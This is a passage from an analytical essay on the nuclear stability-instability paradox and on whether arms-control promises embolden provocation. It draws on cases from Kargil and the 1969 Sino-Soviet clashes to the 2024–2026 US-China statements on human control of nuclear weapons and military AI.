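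Kargil, the usual textbook example of the paradox, falls outside the paradox's cell. Pakistan's nuclear posture threatened first use against a large Indian advance, and Bell and Macdonald think both governments recognised this. McClafferty puts the 2025 fighting in the top-left cell, so the same two rivals can apparently move from one type to another.

This explanation of why earlier tests disagreed is plausible, but it still needs to be tested. A test would require classifying many crises without looking at how they turned out, then checking whether provocations are more common where the scheme predicts them. The classification would involve a lot of judgement. In 1962, for example, the United States could have launched between 1,000 and 2,000 warheads at the Soviet Union, which could have launched far fewer in return. Bell and Macdonald still see little incentive for first use, largely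 because Kennedy doubted that this advantage would protect American cities. The same balance is stable by Kroenig and Trager's main measure, but would be unstable by their stricter one if the American share was above 75%.

The 2017 Doklam standoff also shows how little one crisis can establish. Indian and Chinese troops confronted each other for weeks, apparently without much fear of nuclear war. Yet Bailo and Goldsmith found no general rise in conflict between the two countries after both had nuclear weapons. Nuclear stability may have made the standoff feel safer without making standoffs more frequent, perhaps because neither country cared enough about the border.

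### The Sino-Soviet border clashes of 1969

In March 1969, Chinese and Soviet troops fought over Zhenbao, a small island in a river on their border. According to The National Interest's *In 1969, Russia and China Nearly Went to Nuclear War*, Russian and Chinese accounts now broadly agree that China's leaders planned the clash. The Soviet counterattack caused serious casualties, and another bloody incident followed in Xinjiang in August.

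In 1969 China was a much weaker nuclear power than the Soviet Union. It had tested its first bomb only five years earlier, and Kroenig and Trager date its ability to hit Moscow to 1975. Soviet forces might have destroyed its arsenal on the ground, and American officials speculated at the time that Moscow would attack Chinese nuclear facilities (National Security Archive 2001). Under the standard paradox, a balance this unstable should have made both sides more careful. Kapur's account of Pakistan does not fit well either. Pakistan could hope that fear of nuclear war would restrain India, but China had more to fear from nuclear war than the Soviet Union did.

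The case looks different if stability means what leaders believed about the danger. Chinese leaders seem not to have taken Soviet nuclear threats very seriously at first, but Moscow then began sounding out other governments about a possible strike. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023) reports that news of these approaches convinced Beijing the threats were real. China agreed to negotiate, and talks opened in October. CNA, an American research organisation, calls this a rare case of nuclear threats forcing a state to do something it had been refusing to do. China thus provoked its neighbour at a time when nuclear attack seemed unlikely, and negotiated after coming to see the danger as real.

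That sequence supports the idea that perceived nuclear danger restrains provocation, but it does not show that a feeling of safety caused the clash. China had the world's largest army, so the Soviet Union would have suffered heavy losses in an invasion. China's leaders may also have thought that fighting over a small place would discourage Soviet pressure later. Either reason could have led them to fight without any calculation about nuclear risk. By Bell and Macdonald's criteria, the crisis also looks like a firestorm, which leaders should enter only for vital interests. A river island was hardly a vital interest, though Beijing may have thought its reputation for standing firm was one.

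The threats that brought China to negotiate also made a war by mistake more likely. By mid-October, CNA writes, Chinese leaders suspected on little reliable evidence that the Soviet Union would use the talks as cover for a surprise nuclear attack. Mao Zedong and the rest of the central leadership left Beijing, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert, the only time it has done so. CNA judges that this greatly increased the possibility of accidental or inadvertent escalation.

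The longer record of relations between China and the Soviet Union does not settle whether the paradox holds. Bailo and Goldsmith found little conflict from 1949 to 1964, when only the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, and considerably more once China had them too. That increase is consistent with the paradox, but tensions subsided after about two decades even though both countries kept their weapons, and the level of conflict was not markedly different from that before 1949. The increase also coincided with the ideological split between the two communist governments, which would have damaged relations in any case.

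### The dispute over Ukraine

Ukraine had no nuclear weapons when Russia invaded in February 2022, so the standard paradox cannot describe the fighting between Russia and Ukraine. Scholars who apply it to the war use it to describe relations between Russia and the NATO countries that arm Ukraine. Used this way, the paradox implies that Russia would not have invaded if neither it nor the United States had possessed nuclear weapons.

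Kydd's lesson from the paradox was the opposite of Ashford and Shifrinson's, but they were looking at different parts of the war in Ukraine. Kydd argued that the paradox freed Russia to invade and also freed Western countries to send aid, provided they did not fight Russian forces directly. Ashford and Shifrinson worried that this condition might not hold. They thought two sides in a nuclear stalemate might be more willing to escalate by conventional means, for example if Russia attacked supply routes for Western weapons or its troops ran into NATO troops stationed nearby.

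*Ignore the Paradox* (E-International Relations, 2022), which draws on its authors' own research in the Bailo and Goldsmith study, recommends giving the theory no weight here. It cites the theory's poor statistical record and objects that the paradox does not specify where low-level conflict ends. Kydd drew the line at direct combat between nuclear powers, but also treats Kargil, where India and Pakistan fought each other directly, as an example of the paradox. The essay adds that Russia, being weaker than NATO in conventional forces, had reason to be careful and was in fact acting carefully.

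This last point is weaker evidence against emboldenment than the essay suggests, because a government can avoid attacking NATO while feeling bold enough to attack a country that NATO has not promised to defend. But the vagueness is a defect, because the war in Ukraine cannot test the paradox if both restraint between NATO and Russia and a wider war would have confirmed it.

Park defends a broader version, the "extended" paradox, in which stability between nuclear patrons allows wars involving their non-nuclear partners. On this view, Russia counted on its arsenal to keep NATO from intervening directly in Ukraine, while the danger of nuclear war limited how far the patrons would go. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*, a podcast about Atwell and Logan's research, similarly presents the war in Ukraine as an example of nuclear powers competing indirectly.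 But governments armed other countries at war long before nuclear weapons existed. The United States supplied Britain and the Soviet Union against Germany in 1941, so sending arms to Ukraine does not show that the nuclear balance pushed Western countries towards indirect conflict.

Nuclear stability may have made Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine possible, but it cannot explain the timing. Russia and the United States had been able to destroy each other for decades, and that had changed little in the years just before the invasion. Suh suggests that leaders whose rule is highly personal, such as Vladimir Putin, are often more willing to take risks, which could account for the decision without any emboldening effect from nuclear weapons.

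If nuclear weapons emboldened Russia, they probably did so in the way Kapur describes for Pakistan. NATO had stronger conventional forces, so Russia needed it to stay out of the war. Russia's arsenal could help keep NATO out only if NATO feared that joining could lead to nuclear use. Greater confidence that the war would stay conventional would have made Western intervention less frightening, and so made the invasion riskier for Russia. It is hardest to establish whether Russia needed this protection at all, since Ukraine was not a NATO member and Russian leaders may have expected to win quickly, before anyone could intervene. Records of what they thought NATO would do, and why, would be better evidence of emboldenment than the course of the war has been.

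## Can an agreement embolden as an arsenal does?

Every case of possible emboldenment so far, from Kargil to Ukraine, involves weapons that one side had and the other feared. The standard form of the paradox is also about weapons, and a promise does not change those. If Velm moves its missiles onto submarines, Orsa can no longer destroy them in one attack, whatever either government says. But Velm would still be able to use its missiles first immediately after promising not to.

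However, leaders' fears depend on more than hardware. Rovner (2020), in *Give Instability a Chance?*, discusses "optimum instability", the idea that a state can make a rival cautious by keeping the rival's nuclear forces slightly insecure. Rovner asks whether that caution comes from force posture, declared policy, diplomacy or the psychology of leaders, and expects the answer to differ within a government. Military planners watch the balance of forces, while civilian leaders rely more on what they believe about the other side's intentions. A promise might therefore embolden civilian leaders but not military planners.

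### What a promise needs

A promise about nuclear weapons can embolden a government in the way the paradox describes only if three things are true:

1. Someone who is considering a provocation believes the promise.
2. The promise lowers a risk that was holding that person back.
3. The promise leaves the provocation open.

Leaders may only partly believe that an agreement will hold in wartime. Suppose Orsa's leaders think that seizing the ridge has a 1% chance of leading to nuclear war, and would go ahead if the chance fell below 0.7%. If both countries put their weapons on submarines and the chance halves to 0.5%, Orsa attacks. Now suppose the two countries instead make a promise that would halve the chance if both kept it in wartime. Orsa's leaders think the promise has a one-in-five chance of surviving the first day of fighting, so their estimate falls only to 0.9% and they don't attack.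 They would attack only if they thought the promise was more than 60% likely to hold.

The promise must also address the danger the leader fears. A pledge not to strike first does little to reassure a leader who worries about a faulty radar, and a pledge of human control does little if the worry is that a human will order a launch.

Whether the provocation is "open" depends on the expected penalty as well as the wording. An agreement can forbid border raids in the same paragraph as nuclear attacks, but if nobody expects a penalty for a raid, raiding remains as much an option as before.

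### Risk compensation, moral hazard and lulling

If an agreement emboldened states, that would be a case of risk compensation, in which people who feel better protected behave less carefully. A cyclist, for example, might ride faster downhill when wearing a helmet. The helmet may still do more good than harm, depending on how much faster the cyclist goes.

Moral hazard means taking a risk because someone else will bear the loss. For example, a tourist with full insurance might drive a hire car down a rocky track. The track is just as likely to damage an insured car, but the insurer will pay for the repairs.

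Lulling means that vigilance drops without anyone taking a new risk. For example, if a factory fits better locks and the night guard then stops walking the rounds, a burglar who was already planning to break in has an easier job.

A clash soon after an agreement could come from any of these, so the clash alone does not show that the agreement made anyone bolder. The cause affects which remedy would work. If the agreement made the victim less watchful, the victim can solve much of the problem by continuing its patrols. Patrols would do less to stop an attacker who no longer fears nuclear war.

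### No first use and the defence of Europe

From its foundation in 1949, NATO relied on American readiness to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe. In the spring of 1982, four former American officials proposed in *Foreign Affairs* that the alliance study giving up this policy. They were McGeorge Bundy and Robert McNamara, national security adviser and defence secretary in the 1960s; George Kennan, a former ambassador to Moscow; and Gerard Smith, who had led the first talks on limiting strategic arms. Bundy and McNamara sent President Reagan an advance copy, which is in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Freeze/Nuclear Policy (3)* (2021), a digitised folder of White House papers.

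The four argued that nobody had ever given a persuasive reason to expect even the smallest nuclear strike to stay limited. The one clear "firebreak" against general nuclear war was therefore between conventional weapons and nuclear weapons of any size. NATO planned to use nuclear weapons first if necessary, but that threat was becoming less credible as both arsenals grew. The four would have kept nuclear weapons to deter a nuclear attack, including one on West Germany, and met a conventional attack with conventional forces.

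Their critics defended coupling, which means keeping conventional war linked to nuclear war so that fear of nuclear war deters conventional war. In *Address by Secretary of State Haig*, a speech of 6 April 1982, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig described how NATO maintained this link. American troops in Europe would fight from the start. If they could not hold, NATO could turn to its nuclear weapons in Europe, which were backed by the missiles and bombers of the United States. No step was automatic, but Soviet leaders could not count on fighting a limited war at limited risk.

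Coupling thus deliberately preserves some nuclear instability. Kroenig and Trager observe that its Cold War advocates avoided the word "destabilize" and preferred phrases such as a "seamless web". Decoupling, the opposite condition, could result from weapons as well as words. Time's *Diplomacy* reports NATO's view that failing to respond to the Soviet Union's new SS-20 missiles would suggest that the United States would no longer risk its own cities for Europe.

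Haig rejected the proposal the day before the four presented it, calling a no-first-use pledge "tantamount to making Europe safe for conventional aggression". Four West Germans replied more fully in the next issue of *Foreign Affairs*: the political scientist Karl Kaiser, the politicians Georg Leber and Alois Mertes, and the retired general Franz-Joseph Schulze. In *A Letter from Germany to U.S. Bishops*, Mertes and Leber (1983) restated the case to the American Catholic bishops, whose draft pastoral letter also opposed first use. They argued that an incalculable risk of destruction had prevented conventional as well as nuclear war in Europe, and that a pledge would make the risk "more calculable" for Moscow and war therefore more likely. They thought stronger conventional defences could not make up for this, because a conventional war would not threaten the Soviet Union's existence. They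 added that a war between the nuclear powers might well turn nuclear despite the pledge.

That addition fits awkwardly with the rest of the argument. Mertes and Leber insisted that Soviet leaders calculated risks very rationally. If a war was likely to turn nuclear whatever NATO had promised, such leaders would have seen this and stayed cautious. The pledge would have emboldened them only if they overestimated how much it reduced the nuclear danger, or if they were already so close to attacking that a modest reduction was enough to persuade them.

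Bundy and his co-authors were just as doubtful that a pledge could remove the danger. In the Reagan Library copy, they concede that neither side could ever be certain the other would keep its word in a large conventional war. In *Deterrence, the Freeze, the Future*, published in The Harvard Crimson, the political scientist Michael Mandelbaum concluded that with about 6,000 American nuclear weapons in Europe, the Soviet Union would not rely on a president's promise never to use them first.

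A pledge would be easier to believe if NATO changed its forces to match. A letter to The New York Review of Books argued that a pledge would be more than an empty gesture because NATO would have to abandon its plans to use tactical nuclear weapons against an invasion it could not otherwise stop. Schulze explains one result that worried soldiers in *Restoring NATO's Flexible Response* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1983). The threat of a nuclear strike forced the Warsaw Pact to disperse its troops, but if NATO had no nuclear weapons in Europe, the Pact could mass them for a breakthrough. The Pact would gain a real military advantage, but it would come from the removal of weapons, so this is a case of the ordinary paradox about arsenals.

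The two sides also disagreed about what was restraining Moscow. Bundy and his co-authors thought the main danger had always been that Soviet leaders might hope for a quick, limited gain before anyone could organise a defence. Troops near the border deter such a move better than a doubtful nuclear threat does. The four expected that a pledge would make conventional aggression less likely because it would push NATO to strengthen those troops.

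Haig replied that the pledge would require bringing back the draft, tripling the armed forces and putting the economy on a wartime footing, steps its supporters seldom proposed. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *No-Nuke Pledge*, a television interview the following evening, Bundy said he saw very little analysis behind that list. He pointed out that Haig, too, wanted conventional forces able to defeat all but the most massive attack, and said NATO should have an adequate conventional defence before it gave up first use. Much of the quarrel was therefore about two different policies, a pledge with reinforcements and a pledge without them. A pledge without reinforcements could plausibly have emboldened a Soviet government that wanted to attack. The Germans feared this would be the outcome, since they doubted that Western European democracies would pay for the reinforcements.

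Schulze also objected that a pledge would create moral hazard. It would relieve both superpowers' homelands of the worst danger while leaving West Germany as the battlefield. Leaders in Moscow or Washington might then accept a war they would have done far more to avoid if their own cities had been at risk. Schulze wanted the allies to share risks equally, and Haig made the same point when he said NATO could not work as a "limited liability corporation".

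Mertes and Leber also objected that the pledge was too narrow. The UN Charter already forbade the first use of any weapon, and they saw no reason to treat an attack with tanks as less forbidden than one with missiles. Pierre Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, raised a similar worry in Speeches-USA's *Reflections on Peace and Security*, asking whether nuclear arms control was meant "to make the world safe for conventional warfare". He wanted limits on conventional forces too. But the German position shows how hard it is to rely on a general ban, because Mertes and Leber would not have needed the nuclear threat if they had trusted the Charter to stop an invasion.

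NATO never made the pledge, so the dispute is evidence only of what experienced people feared would follow from it. The closest thing to a test came in June 1982, when the Soviet Union promised not to use nuclear weapons first. NATO governments gave the promise little weight, and they had reason to doubt it, since Warsaw Pact planning papers revealed after the Cold War included early nuclear strikes. The promise did not noticeably embolden NATO, probably because few people there believed it.

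### Détente and the intervention in Angola

Ten years earlier, during the easing of tension known as détente, the superpowers had made much broader promises. In the *Basic Principles of Relations*, which President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 29 May 1972, they undertook to avoid military confrontations and recognised that seeking "unilateral advantage at the expense of the other", directly or indirectly, was inconsistent with their aims ("The World and Japan" Database, 1972). A year later they signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War (Federation of American Scientists [FAS], 1973). Each side agreed not to threaten or use force against the other, its allies or third countries where this might endanger international peace. If a dispute seemed to risk nuclear war, they would consult at once.

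On paper, the accords also covered lower-level conflict, which the American negotiators had worked for. CIA's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1973) records a meeting in May 1973 at which Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, showed Chinese officials the Soviet draft and the revised one. The Soviet draft mentioned conventional force, but it committed the United States and the Soviet Union outright to removing the danger of nuclear war. The revision made this an objective and tied it more closely to the renunciation of force. Kissinger said the parties could achieve the goal of not using nuclear weapons only if they renounced the use of any force.

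He also hoped the agreement would make aggression riskier for Moscow. A Soviet attack on another country without consulting Washington would break a formal promise during a period of calm, giving the United States grounds to act. Kissinger had good reason to make the accord sound anti-Soviet to a Chinese audience, but the changes in the text support his account.

According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *The Real Question*, the 1973 agreement was a Soviet idea that the United States had turned down twice, and America's NATO allies clearly disliked it.

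Their suspicion seemed justified two years later, when Portugal gave up Angola in 1975 and three movements fought for control. Soviet arms and Cuban troops helped one, the MPLA, win. Cuban troops then fought in Ethiopia, and in 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Many American critics concluded that détente had given Moscow a licence to intervene. In July 1981, in another *Address by Secretary of State Haig*, on arms control, Haig said the Soviet Union had built up its conventional forces during the 1970s and used them "with increasing boldness".

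Haig's explanation was "reverse linkage", in which a government that insists on keeping arms control separate from everything else ends up tolerating aggression to save the negotiations. The intervening state would be emboldened by its rival's wish to keep the agreement, which gives it less reason to fear a trade embargo or a cancelled summit. It need not think that nuclear war has become less likely, as it does in the paradox. An agreement could therefore have this effect even if it did nothing to nuclear risk, and the effect would be stronger the more the rival valued the agreement.

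Angola is poor evidence for either kind. The Soviet Union had been helping the MPLA since the 1960s, well before the accords. The CIA was funding the other movements by the summer of 1975, and South African troops invaded in October to support them. Cuba appears to have decided on its own to send large numbers of combat troops. Congress, which had just seen the end of the Vietnam War, cut off covert aid to the MPLA's opponents within months, much more because of Vietnam than to protect détente. Haig himself said that arms control was not solely to blame, and named Vietnam and Watergate among the causes of American passivity.

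The superpowers did not behave as if the 1973 agreement had made nuclear war unthinkable, either. Four months after signing it, during the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, Brezhnev warned that the Soviet Union might send troops to the Middle East on its own. The United States responded by raising the alert level of its forces worldwide, including its nuclear forces.

The accords clearly failed to restrain intervention. American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy* describes the 1972 declaration as a Soviet draft that the United States accepted almost unchanged and that glossed over the conflicts between the two countries. "Unilateral advantage" had no agreed meaning. Moscow said openly that détente did not rule out support for revolutionary movements, and Washington could hardly accuse it of breaking the rules in Angola while secretly arming the other side. The accords coincided with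 the interventions of the 1970s and may have made the United States a little slower to react to some of them, but there is no good reason to think they caused the one in Angola.

### The Lahore Declaration

The Lahore Declaration allows a firmer judgement because the order of events is clearer. The prime ministers of India and Pakistan signed it on 21 February 1999, promising immediate steps to reduce the risk of accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In a memorandum signed at the same time, their officials agreed that each country would give notice of ballistic missile tests, tell the other about nuclear accidents and continue its moratorium on nuclear testing. The declaration also dealt with lower-level conflict in general terms, committing both governments to work harder to settle their disputes, including Kashmir, and not to interfere in each other's internal affairs.

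The Pakistani generals behind the Kargil operation had already begun it when the nuclear agreement was signed in February, so the agreement cannot have given them the confidence to start. Someone who knew only the public dates, February for the agreement and May for the fighting, might easily conclude that one had led to the other.

The accord could in principle have encouraged the generals to continue, since they had weeks to call the operation off. No known evidence suggests it did, and if Kapur is right that they relied on India's fear of nuclear war, the accord should have made them more cautious. They also probably paid it little attention, since the prime minister who signed it was not running the operation.

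More plausibly, the accord made India less watchful, and its lowered alert along the Line of Control may have helped the intruders stay undetected until May. The weather probably mattered at least as much, because Indian troops normally left many of the highest posts empty in winter. The Lahore accord therefore coincided with the risk-taking and may have made its first stage easier, but it did not make anyone bolder.

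### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The Lahore memorandum also called for an agreement on preventing incidents at sea. One model was the agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 25 May 1972, four days before the Basic Principles.

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly cut across each other's bows and aimed their guns at each other, while aircraft from both sides flew low over the decks. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with two Soviet warships in two days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after passing close to the American carrier *Essex*. Both governments wanted to avoid a war over a collision, but neither navy wanted to be the first to turn away.

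The agreement required ships to keep well clear of each other and to announce their manoeuvres with internationally recognised signals. They could not simulate attacks by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at a ship's bridge. Pilots had to take great care when approaching the other side's ships and could not practise attacks on them. The navies reported violations to each other through their attachés and met every year to review them.

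| Agreement | What it asked the two sides not to do | How either could tell that the other had broken it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea, May 1972 | Simulate attacks, crowd ships, dazzle crews | Crews could see and photograph it |
| Basic Principles, May 1972 | Seek "unilateral advantage" | No agreed test |
| Prevention of Nuclear War, June 1973 | Use or threaten force where this might endanger peace | No agreed test |

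American naval officials reported that serious incidents became less common after the agreement. Its first hard test came in October 1973, when some 150 American and Soviet ships gathered in the Mediterranean during the Arab–Israeli war without a serious collision. Better relations may account for part of the improvement. But the navies kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when many other contacts had stopped, which suggests that they found the agreement useful in its own right. The evidence for reduced risk-taking is stronger for this agreement than for the others discussed here.

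Safer encounters could have encouraged admirals to send ships closer to the other side's coast. An incident in the Black Sea in February 1988 looks a little like this. Two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones that were asserting a right of passage through waters the Soviet Union claimed. But the United States had been sending ships to contest such claims for years, and the agreement governed only how ships behaved when they met, not where they could sail.

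The 1972 agreement also left out submerged submarines. In November 1974 the American missile submarine *James Madison* collided with a Soviet submarine near its base in Scotland. Submarine crews had been trailing each other at close range since before 1972, so the risk of collision was older than the agreement.

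## The 2024 Biden–Xi statement and the pledges that followed

Biden and Xi agreed on a position on nuclear weapons and military AI in Lima on 16 November 2024, but they signed nothing. The agreement takes up two sentences in accounts that each government published separately. It gave officers no list of banned acts like the one in the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which a captain could use to check each manoeuvre.

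### The American and Chinese accounts

According to the White House, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to weigh the dangers carefully and to "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner". The sentence about nuclear weapons does not mention AI and is connected to it only by appearing in a paragraph about AI. Read on its own, it would also rule out an automatic launch system built from simple switches and sensors.

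China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two accounts the next morning. The main one, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), includes the nuclear sentence, with "stressed" in place of "affirmed", but doesn't mention military AI. Less than four hours later, in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a spokesperson listed both points among the "common understandings" the presidents had reached. China therefore endorsed the call for prudence, though anyone who read only the main account would have missed it. The main account also omits the overview's line about making AI safer. Its editors may have been shortening the whole AI passage, or they may have preferred to stress cooperation over risk.

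### What the promise leaves out

The promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a government could hand much of the work around it to machines.

| Area | What a government could do without breaking the promise |
|---|---|
| Warning | Rely on an AI system to judge whether incoming missiles are real |
| Targeting | Have software draw up the strike options from which the president chooses |
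| Delivery | Send the warhead in a vehicle that steers itself and picks its own route |
| Conventional operations | Use AI-controlled drones to follow submarines that carry nuclear missiles |

Neither government defined "human control". A president who studies the evidence for an hour and then orders a strike clearly has it. It is less clear whether a president has it with only six minutes and a single recommended option, or after signing an order years earlier that set the conditions under which a system would launch. The two sides also did not settle whether the human has to be the head of state or could be an officer in a bunker, as in the Soviet Dead Hand system.

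The promise has no means of verification either, and one would be hard to devise. Satellite images can show missile silos but not how a government reaches a decision. An inspector would need access to the software and procedures of nuclear command, which are among the last things either country would reveal, so a rival might learn of a violation only after a launch.

The promise is also not legally binding. It was not ratified and has no expiry date or withdrawal procedure, so a later president could drop it without telling anyone. Such promises can still influence behaviour if officials write them into plans and training, but each government decides separately whether to do so.

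### What each government had already promised

Both governments used the word "maintain", which implies that humans already had control. This was already declared American policy. The Biden administration had promised in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, its main public statement of nuclear policy, to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

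The commitment the United States made on its own in 2022 is broader than the one it made jointly with China in Lima. The 2022 policy requires a human to take part in assessing a missile warning, because that assessment is critical to informing the president. The Lima wording applies only once there is a decision to make.

The United States, Britain and France had made much the same promise in August 2022, at a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. A month after the Lima meeting, Congress added to the annual defence law the related principle that AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

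China had been less explicit. Its no-first-use promise dates from 1964, and its top leaders keep the authority to release nuclear weapons, so letting a machine make that decision would have fitted poorly with its doctrine. In a 2021 position paper, Chinese diplomats also called for human control of weapons that use AI. But in September 2024 China declined to endorse a document on military AI from a summit in Seoul, which about 60 countries supported. The document included a line on human control of nuclear use. Two months later, in Lima, China accepted such a line. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step* (2024) reports that this was the first time it had done so.

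China's refusal to endorse the Seoul document is weak evidence that it wanted to automate nuclear decisions. The document contained many other provisions, and China may have objected to some of those, or to joining a text that an American ally had organised. The Lima statement probably changed little about how either country would decide on nuclear use. The main change was that China had now said publicly what the United States had been saying for two years.

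### Sullivan's modest case for it

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, made fairly limited claims for the statement when he spoke to reporters that day. He called it an important step and the first such statement by the two countries (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). Asked how imminent the threat was, he said he did not believe anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He was more concerned about the long-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything in those spaces".

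On this view, the subject of the agreement mattered less than reaching one. Sullivan said you "need to start somewhere" and chose human control because it was a straightforward proposition. He classed the statement as nuclear risk reduction, meaning practices that help avoid mistakes and miscalculation, rather than arms control, which limits the number and location of a country's weapons.

When a reporter asked whether China had changed its position since Seoul, Sullivan would not speak for Beijing. He said only that the two sides had not had this agreement when the presidents met at Woodside, California, a year earlier. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, likewise found that the American account of the Lima meeting largely repeated the Woodside one, apart from the sentence on nuclear weapons.

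Sullivan's administration had two months left, and he had good reason to present its last summit with Xi as an achievement. His admission that the danger was not imminent is therefore fairly credible, and it matters for judging how much safer the agreement should have made anyone feel. He also said that he was "not projecting that there will be further steps" and that Trump's incoming team had given no assurance it would carry out the agreement.

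### From Lima to the Washington summit

For about eighteen months, the two governments had few commitments on AI to carry out. American and Chinese officials had held a first round of government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that these talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. When Asia Society wrote the paper, ahead of a new dialogue, the Lima statement was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

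The two governments had also wanted different things from Geneva. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to treat the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had once used talks on climate. The United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. A channel that one side values mainly as a sign of good relations may close when relations worsen, which is when it would be most useful.

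Talks resumed under Trump. After he visited China in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In September their negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations (Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September.

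As the visit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that it had produced no formal AI agreement. Each government did issue a list of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". After the eight numbered items, it adds that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

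The memorandum was therefore still a plan. The two militaries already had memoranda from 2014 on notifying each other of major activities and on safe behaviour when their ships and aircraft meet, and in 2015 they added an annex on crisis communication. A new memorandum might improve on these, but ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) noted that the one-page Chinese statement gave few details. In the same report, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make the calmer relationship last. A more lasting relationship would address the weakness that ended the Geneva channel.

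### An incident channel without a definition of an incident

The two governments use different names for the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House says the leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence", while the Chinese list uses "AI". If the American term means only the most advanced models, it may exclude the simpler software that steers a drone or picks out a ship on a radar screen. Reporters have generally taken it to mean AI as a whole, which would include such software.

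According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the channel would let the two sides alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also expected the dialogue to cover testing advanced models before release and ways of keeping human judgment "firmly in command". Trump, however, had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

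EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident, or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

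The two planned arrangements could also cause confusion because they overlap. If a software failure caused an American drone to ram a Chinese destroyer, the collision would be both an AI incident and a military crisis. Officers would need to know which channel to use, and the people answering the AI channel might be experts on language models who know very little about ships.

The November dialogue is also hard to trace. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House had said the dialogue would meet "by November". On 17 November the governments had still not announced a separate date. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, so officials may have made that round part of the summit.

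### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told the business channel CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, and he described it in three ways, all of which AsiaOne quotes:

- humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", SI being short for super intelligence;
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
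- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The word "any" would make the understanding very broad. Since about 1980, American warships have carried guns that can fire at an incoming missile without a sailor's order. If the understanding covered any military decision, an AI system doing the same job would need a human decision for every shot, and that decision would often come too late. The system could still fire by itself if the understanding covers only major actions. Bessent said "major" in two of his three descriptions, so the narrower reading is more likely.

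He did not explain what makes an operation major. It could depend on the number of troops, the expected deaths or the importance of the target, and the two governments might disagree even about an obvious case. China could describe a blockade of Taiwan as law enforcement by its coast guard, not a military operation, while the United States would call it a major military operation.

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes nothing about military operations. It reports Xi's view that the two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Trump said that he and Xi agreed guardrails for AI were good. These remarks don't contradict Bessent, but neither contains the promise he described.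 Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

The only public evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is a television interview with one American official, Bessent. He may well have described it accurately, since China gives up little by making a general promise of human involvement. But the evidence is much weaker than for Lima, where both governments published almost the same sentence within a day. If American and Chinese officers later disagreed about what their presidents had promised, they would have no agreed text to consult.

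The understanding also required little change to existing policy. A Pentagon directive of 2012, revised in 2023, required that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" when using autonomous weapons. China told a UN meeting in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using such weapons, but its narrow definition excluded any weapon that a human could still switch off. Both countries could probably accept "a human being involved" without withdrawing any weapon system.

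The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, their fourth meeting of the year. They could put the understanding in writing there, though AsiaOne lists tariffs as the unfinished business for that meeting.

### The declaration with Russia

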